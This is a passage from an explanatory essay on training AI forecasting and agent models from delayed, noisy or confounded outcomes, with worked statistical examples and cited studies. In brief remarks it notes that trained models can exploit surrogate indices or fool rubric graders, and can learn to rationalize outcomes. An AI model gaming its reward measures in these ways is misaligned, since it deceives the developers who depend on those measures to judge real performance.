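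In *Display advertising*, Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) tested Chapelle's model on two months of clicks from the advertising company Criteo. Fitting it was unreliable, particularly in the first two weeks, when few purchases had arrived. They proposed first fitting an ordinary model that counts every pending click as a "no", then correcting its estimates for the delay. This gave better predictions and took about two minutes instead of 42. Both methods assume that the true probability of a purchase stays constant over time.

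Another approach keeps the labels but changes their weights. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) uses importance weights to correct for purchases that have not happened yet. In the example, each "yes" seen after six months would count twice and each pending question would count as 0.82 of a "no", giving totals of 30 "yes" and 70 "no". Yasui and Fujita report that their method outperformed an existing one on stored data and in live use. However, the weights become very large when few outcomes have arrived. After one week, each "yes" in the example would count 52 times.

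Advertisers can estimate delays from very large numbers of similar clicks, but forecasting questions are fewer and more varied. For instance, the time a parliament takes to pass a bill depends on the parliamentary calendar, so it is of little use in predicting when a company will announce a merger. These methods are therefore likely to work best for language models that perform one task many times, such as writing sales messages.

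### Using early measurements instead

A developer can also replace a late outcome with a surrogate, an early measurement that helps predict it. Medical researchers do this when they use tumour size to judge a cancer drug before they know how long patients will survive. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. Let *S* stand for the early measurements, *X* for what was known about each person beforehand, and *Y* for the late outcome. Older data, in which *Y* is already known, supplies the surrogate index:

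*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].

A person's index is the average late outcome among people with the same measurements and characteristics. In a new randomized experiment, the estimated long-term effect of an action is the average index among people who received it minus the average among those who did not.

The estimate is valid under three conditions. First, the experiment must assign the action at random, or at least independently of anything relevant that *X* leaves out. Second, once *S* and *X* are known, knowing whether someone received the action must not help predict *Y*. This condition, called surrogacy, fails if the action affects the outcome in a way that the early measurements miss. Third, the early measurements must predict the outcome the same way in the new experiment as in the older data, a condition called comparability.

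Athey and colleagues use clickbait to show how an index based on early outcomes can mislead. In data from informative ads, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait ad attracts clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks would overrate it. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error. Early and late effects can also have opposite signs. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this as the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces the number of users who stay.

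Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where a randomized trial had followed participants for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers built the index from three other sites and applied it to Riverside's early results. It gave an estimate of 6.1 points with six quarters of data, but only 1.1 with one quarter. Assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect faded. But the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year result. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked in several studies.

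A policy can also be trained on surrogates. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used them to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should receive a discount. The first experiment covered about 45,000 subscribers and cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks. The researchers predicted each subscriber's long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, then chose the policy that maximized predicted revenue. When the actual revenue became known, they trained a second policy on it. The two policies performed about equally well, and both did better than one trained on short-term revenue alone.

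In a second experiment with about 95,000 subscribers, Yang and colleagues kept assigning some offers at random, which let them check the policy and update it if subscribers' behaviour changed. They estimate that the two experiments added $4–5 million in revenue over three years.

The policy in these experiments could choose only from a short list of offers, but a language model can write any text, so it has far more ways to raise a surrogate index without improving the outcome. Training rewards the model for finding them, so an index that worked for older outputs can fail on newer ones. A developer who uses such an index would need to keep collecting the delayed outcomes and refit the index as they arrive.

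### Learning from revised forecasts

When a model forecasts the same event repeatedly, its later forecasts can serve as early feedback on its first ones. This is the idea behind temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced in 1988. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.30 in January and 0.45 in February, after reading another month of news. Training moves the January forecast part of the way towards 0.45, without waiting for the outcome. The training error for each forecast is

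*δₜ* = *pₜ₊₁* − *pₜ*,

where *pₜ* is the forecast at time *t*. For the final forecast, the actual outcome, 0 or 1, takes the place of *pₜ₊₁*.

A single revision to a forecast may only reflect surprising news. But over many questions, a good forecaster's revisions should average zero, because any change it could have predicted should already be in its forecast. If a model's February forecasts are consistently higher than its January forecasts for the same questions, at least one set is wrong. Temporal-difference learning assumes that the later forecasts are better, which is reasonable if the model has more evidence by then and uses it well.

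This method can also handle censoring. Six months into the 100-question example, 15 questions have resolved to "yes" and have a target of 1. If the model correctly gives the other 85 a probability of 17.6 per cent, the average target is 0.30, the true frequency. Leaving out the resolved questions would lower the average to 0.176. But the method depends on the model's six-month forecasts being right, which nobody can confirm until the year ends. A model that answered 0.5 to everything and never revised would show no error until the first event resolved. Real outcomes therefore still have to correct the later forecasts, and the correction takes time to reach the earlier ones.

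*AlphaBet*, the system that Ye and colleagues trained to forecast each event on several dates, scores every forecast against the final outcome instead of using temporal-difference learning. Training therefore has to wait until the event resolves.

Ye and colleagues tested a version that kept a notebook of evidence and beliefs from one forecast date to the next. It did slightly worse than the version that started from scratch each time, with a Brier score of 0.630 against 0.626 on one test and 0.545 against 0.528 on another. They suggest this happened because training rewarded each forecast separately, so the model got no direct credit for notes that helped with later forecasts.

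## How much can a model learn from few and noisy outcomes?

A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, however many forecasts a developer scores against it. The answers to 10,000 questions therefore contain at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of plain text. Each outcome also depends partly on luck, so a single one can reward the worse of two forecasts.

### Telling a good forecaster from a bad one

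In the earlier example, an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. Forecaster A says 0.7 and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while forecaster B exaggerates to 0.9 and has an expected score of 0.25. B still gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 70 per cent of the time. A is better by 0.04 on average because A wins by a much larger margin when the event does not happen.

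On any one question, B's score is either 0.08 better than A's (0.01 against 0.09) or 0.32 worse (0.81 against 0.49). The standard deviation of the difference is 0.18, so the average difference over *n* independent questions has a standard error of 0.18/√*n*. It takes about 84 questions for the gap of 0.04 to equal two standard errors, and even then B would have the better average score about 2 per cent of the time.

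Smaller errors take many more questions to detect. If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster is off by *δ*, the expected Brier score worsens by *δ*², and detecting the error takes 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*² questions. If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.75, that is about 1,300 questions.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Paleka and colleagues warn that forecasting benchmarks can reward gambling. In their example, someone in 2023 is forecasting American politics in 2025, and hundreds of questions might depend on who wins the presidential election, which is still a coin toss. A forecaster who answered as if one candidate were certain to win would have a good chance of scoring better on nearly all of them than one who gave honest probabilities, because they are in effect a single question.

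Real contests have the same limits. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the result gives almost no evidence about which team was better. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points, a statistically significant difference.

A LessWrong post, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, argues that noise is a solved problem. It notes that a language model first learning to predict text is sometimes penalized for a good prediction because the next word was a typo, but these errors average out if the developer gradually reduces the size of the updates. This works with the trillions of tokens used in that stage of training, but outcome datasets have only thousands or tens of thousands of questions.

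With so few questions, a model mostly learns to correct errors that it makes across all of them. If it is overconfident about everything, every question provides some evidence of that. It learns much less about any particular kind of event. Lee and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, which happen once every four years and differ so much that a model can learn little about the next one from the result of the last.

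### How standard GRPO teaches overconfidence

GRPO in its original form makes the noise worse. Suppose half of a group's forecasts are 0.7, like A's, and half are 0.9, like B's. The table gives the advantage of the 0.9 forecasts when the reward is the negative Brier score.

| Advantage of forecasting 0.9 | If it happens (70%) | If it does not (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average subtracted | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
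| Then divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the average correctly gives the 0.9 forecast a negative advantage overall. But dividing by the standard deviation makes a narrow win count as much as a heavy loss, so training reinforces whichever forecast wins more often.

Ye and colleagues derived the probability that this version of GRPO pushes the model towards. For a yes-or-no question and a large group, it is approximately

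(*p*/*σ*₁) / (*p*/*σ*₁ + (1 − *p*)/*σ*₀),

where *p* is the true probability given the evidence the model has read, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₀ are the standard deviations of the group's scores if the event happens and if it does not. In the example they are 0.04 and 0.16, which gives a target of 0.90 instead of 0.70. The target then moves as the model does. Once the forecasts are split between 0.9 and 0.99, it is about 0.98.

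Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this on invented data with known probabilities. Standard GRPO drove forecasts to the lowest available value when the true probability was below 0.5 and to the highest when it was above. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether switching off one gene would strongly affect a cell's activity, using results from real experiments. The calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Accuracy barely differed, at 67 and 68 per cent, so a developer who checked only whether forecasts fell on the right side of 50 per cent would have missed the problem.

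### What outcome training has achieved

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, then on 100,000 more that a language model had written from news and other data. The model received news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and gave a probability, with the negative Brier score as its reward. It trained on each question only once, in date order. Repeating questions led to severe overfitting, so developers can't easily make up for scarce outcomes by reusing them.

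With standard GRPO, 39 per cent of the model's forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. When asked whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it called the chance "almost zero" and answered 0.000. Without the division, only 8 per cent of forecasts were that extreme, but some of the reasoning turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The developers made this less common by adding penalties for it.

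They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from each reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. In their version, the baseline is a learned estimate of the reward. The results below are for 1,265 later Polymarket questions, and the ReMax forecasts combine seven runs of the model.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion-weight model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
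| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division, 110,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax forecasts were significantly better than those of o1, then a leading model and probably 10 to 100 times larger. Part of that lead may come from combining seven runs. The difference between ReMax and the modified GRPO is too small to show which is better. Both produced forecasts much worse than the market's.

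In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues used the ReMax forecasts to bet on one share per question, buying "yes" when the forecast was above the market price and "no" when it was below, and added a cent per share for costs. The bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, a return of 12 per cent. Bets based on o1's forecasts made $39. A forecaster can profit while being less accurate than the market, because each bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price. Nearly all the profit came from questions with market prices between 40 and 60 per cent. If the questions were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14, so the profit is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over o1 could be. The simulation assumes that every share could have been bought at the quoted price.

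Mantic had similar success with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes training it on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date, with research done beforehand by other AI agents. The model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This means the probability it gave to what actually happened rose from a geometric average of about 65 per cent to 69 per cent. The trained model scored marginally higher than the best general models tested, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

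Training added 7 points when the model had the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, but only 3 without them. Without them, the model never reached the score that the untrained model had with them. Training helped the model use evidence but didn't make up for a lack of it, which fits the small amount of information in the outcomes.

Mantic rewarded the model with the Brier score because training was less stable with the log score, which can produce much larger penalties. The choice may matter little for the final result. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained gpt-oss-120b with five proper scoring rules and tested it on 965 questions. Its Brier score fell from 0.1861 to 0.1648 after training on the Brier score and to 0.1653 after training on the log score. The worst of the five results, 0.1731, came from a rule that concentrates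 on distinctions near 50 per cent, although only 28.5 per cent of the events happened.

### Replacing part of the luck with an estimate

A developer can reduce the noise by rewarding the model for agreeing with a good estimate of the probability instead of with the outcome. In sport, past games can supply the estimate. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to predict the winners of American football games in progress. Rewards based on each game's result failed. When they instead used the share of past teams that had won from a similar position, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market. A simple table of past results achieved the same Brier score, so the experiment shows that the reward works but not that the task needs a language model.

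Most political and economic events have no such table, but they may have a market price. Lee and colleagues argue that the price is the better label when there are few similar cases, and the outcome is better when there are many. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, estimating that chance from a single outcome gives an expected squared error of 0.21. A price that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01. Averaging the outcomes of 21 similar events would be equally accurate, and averaging more would be more accurate. A model trained only on prices would also struggle to become more accurate than the market.

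Mantic's later system, which does its own research, combines both kinds of label. Its post for Thinking Machines illustrates the problem with a simulated numerical question, on which an overconfident forecast beats a calibrated one 60 per cent of the time despite having a much worse average log score. Mantic therefore mixes the log score for the actual outcome with the expected log score under a reference forecast, which comes from an ensemble of leading AI models. If *λ* is the weight on the actual outcome, a mixture of this kind has the form

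*r* = *λ* ln *p*(*y*) + (1 − *λ*) Σₖ *q*(*k*) ln *p*(*k*),

where *p* is the model's forecast, *y* is what happened, *q* is the ensemble's forecast, and the sum covers every possible answer *k*.

The second term doesn't depend on the outcome, so luck affects only the first. With *λ* = 0.5, the variance due to luck falls to a quarter of what it was. If forecasters A and B were scored with this mixture of Brier scores, and the ensemble gave the correct probability of 0.7, telling them apart would take 21 questions instead of 84.

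But the model also learns the ensemble's mistakes. If the true probability is *π*, the expected reward is highest when the model forecasts *λπ* + (1 − *λ*)*q*. If the ensemble forecasts 0.8 when the true probability is 0.7, a model trained with *λ* = 0.5 would learn to forecast 0.75, and training on more questions of the same kind would not correct the error. Raising *λ* reduces this bias but brings back the noise, so a developer with more outcomes can use a higher *λ*.

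Mantic applied this reward to Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them at a time, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). On 200 numerical questions, the trained model was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on its medium setting, at one fifteenth of the cost per forecast. Mantic had also changed the starting model, the questions and the research tools since its first post, so comparing this system with the earlier one does not show how much the mixed reward contributed.

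### Dividing one result among hundreds of steps

An agent that runs a business or a research project may take hundreds of steps before it gets a result, and the developer then has to work out which steps helped. This is called the credit assignment problem. If 200 steps contribute equally and independently to a result, each accounts for 1/200 of the variation. Detecting one step's effect at two standard errors would then take about 800 complete runs, even if luck played no part in the result.

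GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a wasted search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the search that found the answer. Over many attempts, useful steps should appear more often in the successful ones.

One reward per forecast can be enough to train an agent that takes a moderate number of steps. Ye and colleagues trained their forecasting agent this way, although it made many searches and other tool calls before answering (the untrained model averaged about 12). To find out what had improved, they had the untrained and trained models forecast without searching, using the articles each had collected earlier. The untrained model had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.702 with its own articles and 0.686 with the trained model's. The trained model scored 0.642 with the untrained model's articles and 0.628 with its own. Two unrelated models also forecast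 slightly better with the trained model's articles, so training had improved the searches, but about four fifths of the agent's gain came from better use of the articles.

**Baselines** reduce noise by subtracting an expected reward from the actual one, so that an attempt at an easy task gets no credit merely because the task was easy. The average update stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the output being judged. GRPO's group average comes close to meeting this condition, but it requires several attempts from the same starting point, which is rarely possible with a real customer. It also removes less of the noise from luck when the model acts than when it forecasts, because all forecasts of an event share one outcome, while each attempt at a sale has its own. A baseline for the whole attempt also does not show how much each step contributed.

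**Learned value functions** estimate the final reward from any point along the way. The change in the estimate after a step can then serve as that step's credit. An agent trying to make a sale might produce these estimates:

| What happens | Estimated chance of a sale | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts | 20% | |
| It researches the customer | 25% | +0.05 |
| It sends a tailored proposal | 50% | +0.25 |
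| It answers a question late | 35% | −0.15 |
| The customer buys | 100% | +0.65 |

The late answer loses credit even though the sale succeeded. This method works only if the estimates are accurate, and learning them also requires outcomes. In the gene experiments, Bereket and Leskovec compared PPO, an older method with a learned value function, with GRPO without the division. They found almost no difference, with calibration errors of 0.038 and 0.036. But that task required only a single answer, so there was little chance for the value function to help.

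**Return redistribution** uses such changes as the reward. RUDDER, a method from Sepp Hochreiter's group in Linz, trains a recurrent neural network on completed runs to predict the final result from the steps so far. The change in the prediction at each step becomes the immediate reward for that step. The rewards add up to the original result, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent no longer has to connect an early step with a distant outcome. The method needs enough completed runs to train the predictor, and it rewards steps that are followed by success, whether or not they caused it. Its original tests used small artificial tasks and Atari games, which can supply far more runs than a business or a clinic.

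**Rubric rewards** score intermediate steps against written criteria, such as whether the agent checked a primary source. They arrive immediately and show which step was good, but they are reliable only if meeting the criteria leads to better outcomes and the agent can't fool the grader. The best evidence for scoring steps comes from mathematics. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found that a reward model trained on human labels for each step was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. However, a grader can check a mathematical step as soon as it is written, while nobody can be sure a step in a sales campaign was right until the customer decides.

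Evidence from forecasting is thinner. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that rewards for individual steps have improved some numerical forecasting models. It also warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize that outcome. Turtel and colleagues penalized gibberish as part of a simple rubric that could also reward the quality of the model's explanation. Gibberish and extreme forecasts both became less common, but the training set had grown at the same time. Singh and colleagues instead let the reward change only how the model states its forecast, not its reasoning. In their experiments, ordinary training corrupted the reasoning, while this version kept it consistent with the forecast.

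## How can one tell whether the AI's output caused the outcome?

A complete output, like a single step, can come before a success without causing it. A customer who buys after reading an AI's sales message might have bought without it.

Statisticians define the effect of an action by comparing potential outcomes. For case *i*, *Yᵢ*(1) is the outcome if someone uses the AI's advice, and *Yᵢ*(0) is the outcome if nobody does. The effect is *Yᵢ*(1) − *Yᵢ*(0). Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the effect in a single case. Researchers can estimate the average effect over many cases, but a simple comparison works only if the cases where someone used the advice resemble those where nobody did.

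### How helpful advice can look harmful

Suppose an organization handles 1,000 hard cases and 1,000 easy ones, and its staff mostly turn to the AI when a case is hard.

| Successful cases | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Easy | 180 of 200 (90%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| All | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

Advice raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in hard cases and 5 in easy ones, yet the overall success rate is lower with advice than without it. Difficulty is a confounder, because staff use the advice more often in hard cases, which are also less likely to succeed. A developer who used the overall rates as a reward would teach the model to withhold advice, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not correct the error.

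Since hard and easy cases are equally common, using the advice in every case would give a success rate of 70 per cent, the average of 50 and 90. Never using it would give 62.5 per cent. The average effect of the advice is therefore +7.5 percentage points, not −18.

Inverse-propensity weighting reaches the same answer by giving more weight to cases that received an unlikely action. Staff used advice in 80 per cent of hard cases, so each hard case with advice counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. They used it in only 20 per cent of easy cases, so each easy case with advice counts five times. The estimated success rate if every case received action *a* is

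*V*(*a*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[*Aᵢ* = *a*] *Yᵢ* / *P*(*a* | *Xᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of cases, *Aᵢ* is the action taken in case *i*, *Xᵢ* is what the records show about the case (here, its difficulty), and 1[*Aᵢ* = *a*] is 1 if the case received action *a* and 0 otherwise. In the example:

- with advice, (400/0.8 + 180/0.2) / 2,000 = 70%
- without advice, (80/0.2 + 680/0.8) / 2,000 = 62.5%

A developer can also use the same records to evaluate an untried policy, such as using advice only in hard cases. The estimate for that policy is (400/0.8 + 680/0.8) / 2,000 = 67.5 per cent. With this method, called off-policy evaluation, a developer can use an old model's records to estimate how a new model would have performed.

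### What breaks the weights

The weights are wrong if the records omit a reason for using the advice that also affects success. If nobody had recorded difficulty, the probability of use would appear to be 50 per cent in every case, and weighting would give the same misleading 58 and 76 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example with engines of two hidden grades, equally common. If the operator keeps an engine running, its chance of deteriorating is 30 per cent for one grade and 70 per cent for the other, or 50 per cent on average. But the operator keeps the worse grade running three times as often, so the recorded rate is 60 per cent. Recording the grade and adjusting for it removes nearly all the error.

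Ratings from a language model's users have this problem when the same people write the prompts and judge the replies. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask specialized questions and like replies full of jargon. A reward model trained on their ratings might learn that everyone likes jargon. In the paper's experiment, some raters cared about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. When each group's prompts came only from its own subject, all three reward models tested were less than 55 per cent accurate on the other group's prompts (guessing would give 50 per cent). Mixing the prompts improved accuracy.

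Weighting also fails when some actions are very rare. If staff had used advice in 999 of the 1,000 hard cases, the remaining case would count 1,000 times, and the estimated success rate for hard cases without advice would be 0 or 100 per cent. If they had used it in all 1,000, the records would contain no evidence about hard cases without advice. A new language model may often write replies that the old one would almost never have written, so this is a common problem.

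*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) explains that long sequences make the problem worse because the weights multiply. Suppose the old policy made ten yes-or-no decisions by tossing a coin. Only about one record in 1,024 would match all ten decisions of a new policy, and that record would count 1,024 times. With 20 decisions, only about one record in a million would match.

The importance ratios for long replies have the same weakness. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proposes ignoring the exact wording and giving more weight to old replies that are close in meaning to the new model's. This makes the estimate more stable, but it requires replies with similar meanings to have similar outcomes, which may not hold for two sales messages that are nearly identical except for the price.

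### Ignored advice, missing outcomes and spillover

People often follow advice selectively, for example when it agrees with what they already planned to do. Comparing outcomes where they followed the AI's advice with outcomes where they didn't may therefore measure their own judgement more than the AI's.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail. An algorithm made a recommendation in every case, and the judge saw it in about half of them, chosen at random. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 24.5 per cent when the judge had, so seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. If advice changes one decision in 18, its average effect over all cases is one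 eighteenth of its effect on the decisions it changes. Detecting an effect that small takes more than 300 times as many cases as it would if the advice changed every decision.

Bail decisions also create selective labels, meaning that the decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. If people stay in jail, nobody learns whether they would have committed a crime after release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict these very outcomes. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants likewise learns only how well the people it hired perform. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that if experts always reject a certain kind of case, a model can only extrapolate to it from other cases.

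One can ask experts what would have happened, as *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does for patients whose recovery was never observed. But this relies on human judgment, which outcome training was supposed to replace.

Finally, advice given to one person can affect someone else. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and half of them use an AI to write their applications. If the AI's users get 14 of the jobs and the others get 6, their success rates are 28 and 12 per cent. But the AI has created no jobs, and if all 100 applicants used it, the success rate would still be 20 per cent. Rewarding a model for its users' success would therefore train it to help them get jobs that would otherwise go to other applicants.

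### Ways to estimate the effect

The strongest methods create or record random variation in who receives which output. Weaker methods depend on the organization using the AI (the deployer) to have recorded the right information. The table lists the methods from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What the deployer must record | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized holdout | Everyone's assigned group and outcome, including people who never used the AI | Spillover between groups, missing outcomes |
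| Logged randomization | The situation, the option chosen, its probability at the time, and the outcome | Very small probabilities, unrecorded overrides |
| Natural experiment | The event that changed access to the AI, plus use and outcomes with and without that change | The event may affect outcomes in some other way |
| Adjustment and doubly robust estimates | Everything known beforehand that influenced both use and outcome | Unrecorded reasons for use |

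**Randomized holdouts** withhold the AI from a randomly chosen group. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Over 153 days, *Selling in the Wild* (2026) randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to a trained sales agent, a general-purpose leading model or no agent. It compared the trained agent with no agent by revenue per visitor. Revenue per conversation could be misleading because people who choose to chat may already be more likely to buy. The two AI agents had the same chat window, greeting, tools and instructions, so that any difference in their results would come from the models.

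Outcomes can go missing even in a randomized trial. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at Alibaba in which 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service workers received an AI assistant. The two groups handled about 2.56 million chats in four weeks, but customers rated only about 15 per cent of them. If the assistant changed which customers left a rating, comparing the groups' average ratings would be misleading.

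In the bail trial, randomization let researchers compare the number of mistakes without knowing what detained people would have done if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 arrested people, and the judge releases 700 of them. Without recommendations, 140 of those released commit a crime and 560 do not. With recommendations, 120 do and 580 do not, so the judge releases 20 fewer people who offend. The other kind of mistake is detaining someone who would not have offended. If *K* people in each group would not offend if released, the judge makes *K* − 560 such mistakes without recommendations and *K* − 580 with them, which is 20 fewer whatever *K* is.

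This calculation assumes that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision. In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The algorithm alone would have made more mistakes, mostly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended.

Where effects can spread from person to person, a deployer may have to randomize whole schools, hospitals or towns, as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends when it isn't possible to limit exposure to individuals. Detecting the same effect then takes more people, because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. Holdouts also raise questions of consent.

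**Logged randomization** means continually randomizing some of the AI's choices and recording the probability of each choice. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that did this for the MSN homepage. It chose a news article at random 33 per cent of the time and otherwise used its current best policy. If there were 20 articles, each would have at least a 1.65 per cent chance of appearing. Each click is weighted by the inverse of that chance when evaluating another policy, so no click would count more than about 61 times. Researchers can use such records to evaluate many policies that were never in use, whereas a holdout tests only the versions it includes.

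MSN's editors sometimes replaced the system's choice with their own. A log that paired the editors' article with the system's probability would give wrong weights, so Agarwal and colleagues record the system's choice and its probability at the moment of decision. They also wait the same amount of time for every outcome, because articles that attract quick clicks would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

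Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a deployer can often record the probability of a reply. But any particular long reply is so improbable that randomizing among a few prompts or sales strategies is more practical. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses logged clicks to learn which prompt suits which user. It also counts a click on one sentence as evidence for prompts that produce similar sentences, which reduces noise when there are many prompts.

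**Natural experiments** use variation that somebody else created, such as a gradual roll-out or an eligibility threshold. Suppose staff normally use an AI in 50 per cent of cases, and 66 per cent of all cases succeed. During unexpected outages they can't use it, and 62 per cent succeed. The 4-point drop comes from the half of cases in which staff would have used the AI, so the AI's effect in those cases is 4/0.5 = 8 percentage points. This reasoning fails if the outage also shuts down the customer database, because that could also lower the success rate. Rawat describes a medical example in which researchers used families' travel time to a specialist hospital to estimate the effect of intensive care on newborns. Their method works only if travel time has no effect on a baby's health other than by changing the chance of admission.

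**Adjustment** compares cases that look alike in the records, by grouping or weighting them or by predicting their outcomes. A doubly robust estimate combines predictions with weights. Suppose a model predicts that advice succeeds in 60 per cent of hard cases and 90 per cent of easy ones, for an average of 75 per cent. The 800 hard cases with advice had 80 fewer successes than predicted. Dividing 80 by 0.8, the probability that a hard case receives advice, gives 100, or 5 per cent of all 2,000 cases. Subtracting this from 75 per cent gives the correct 70 per cent. If the predictions had been right and the probabilities wrong, the prediction errors would have averaged zero, so the wrong weights would not have biased the estimate.

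The estimate is therefore correct if either part is correct. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same principle to training on human preferences. However, both parts can be wrong if the data doesn't record why people used the AI's output.

Clicks and copied text are harder to correct for bias because a user who does neither may still be satisfied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, note that people often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, even if they like it. Their method estimates how likely a user is to be satisfied and how likely a satisfied user is to click or copy. Trained on simulated feedback from three datasets, their reward model explained 31, 52 and 79 per cent of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 12, 15 and 55 per cent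 for a model that treated inaction as dissatisfaction. Ordinary inverse-propensity weighting explained 6 per cent on the first dataset, less than the 12 per cent explained without any correction.

This success may not carry over to real users. If people copy 20 per cent of replies, they might like all of them and copy one in five, or like 40 per cent and copy half of those. The copying rate alone isn't enough to tell which is true. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased only if its estimates of satisfaction and action are already correct. One could check by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied.

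When important reasons are missing from the records, reporting a range may be more honest than reporting a single estimate. In the bail example without recommendations, 140 of the 700 people released committed a crime. If the judge had released all 1,000, the crime rate could have been anywhere from 14 to 44 per cent, depending on how many of the 300 who stayed in jail would have committed one. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) narrows such ranges by making assumptions about how much the unseen cases differ from the others.

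Rawat reports that this approach becomes much less useful over many decisions. In one analysis of treatment records, the conclusions held even if a hidden factor could multiply the odds of choosing a treatment by five, as long as it affected only one decision. If it could affect every decision, a factor of about 1.5 was enough to make the range uninformative.

### Conditional forecasts are not causal estimates

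A forecasting model can estimate how likely Y is if X happens, but that estimate does not show whether X would cause Y. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the American economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. Voters might choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it might stay bad whoever wins.

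Suppose the economy has a 50 per cent chance of being bad before the election. The Democrats have a 70 per cent chance of winning if it is bad and 30 per cent if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has an 80 per cent chance of being bad the next year, and a good one has a 20 per cent chance of becoming bad. The correct conditional forecasts are then:

- if the Democrats win, 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%
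- if the Republicans win, 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%

The difference is 24 points, although the election result has no effect on the economy. A proper scoring rule would still reward a model for answering 62 and 38, because those are the true conditional probabilities. As with Mantic's paired company forecasts, only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored. Even scoring many such forecasts would teach the model to predict what accompanies a victory rather than what the victory causes.

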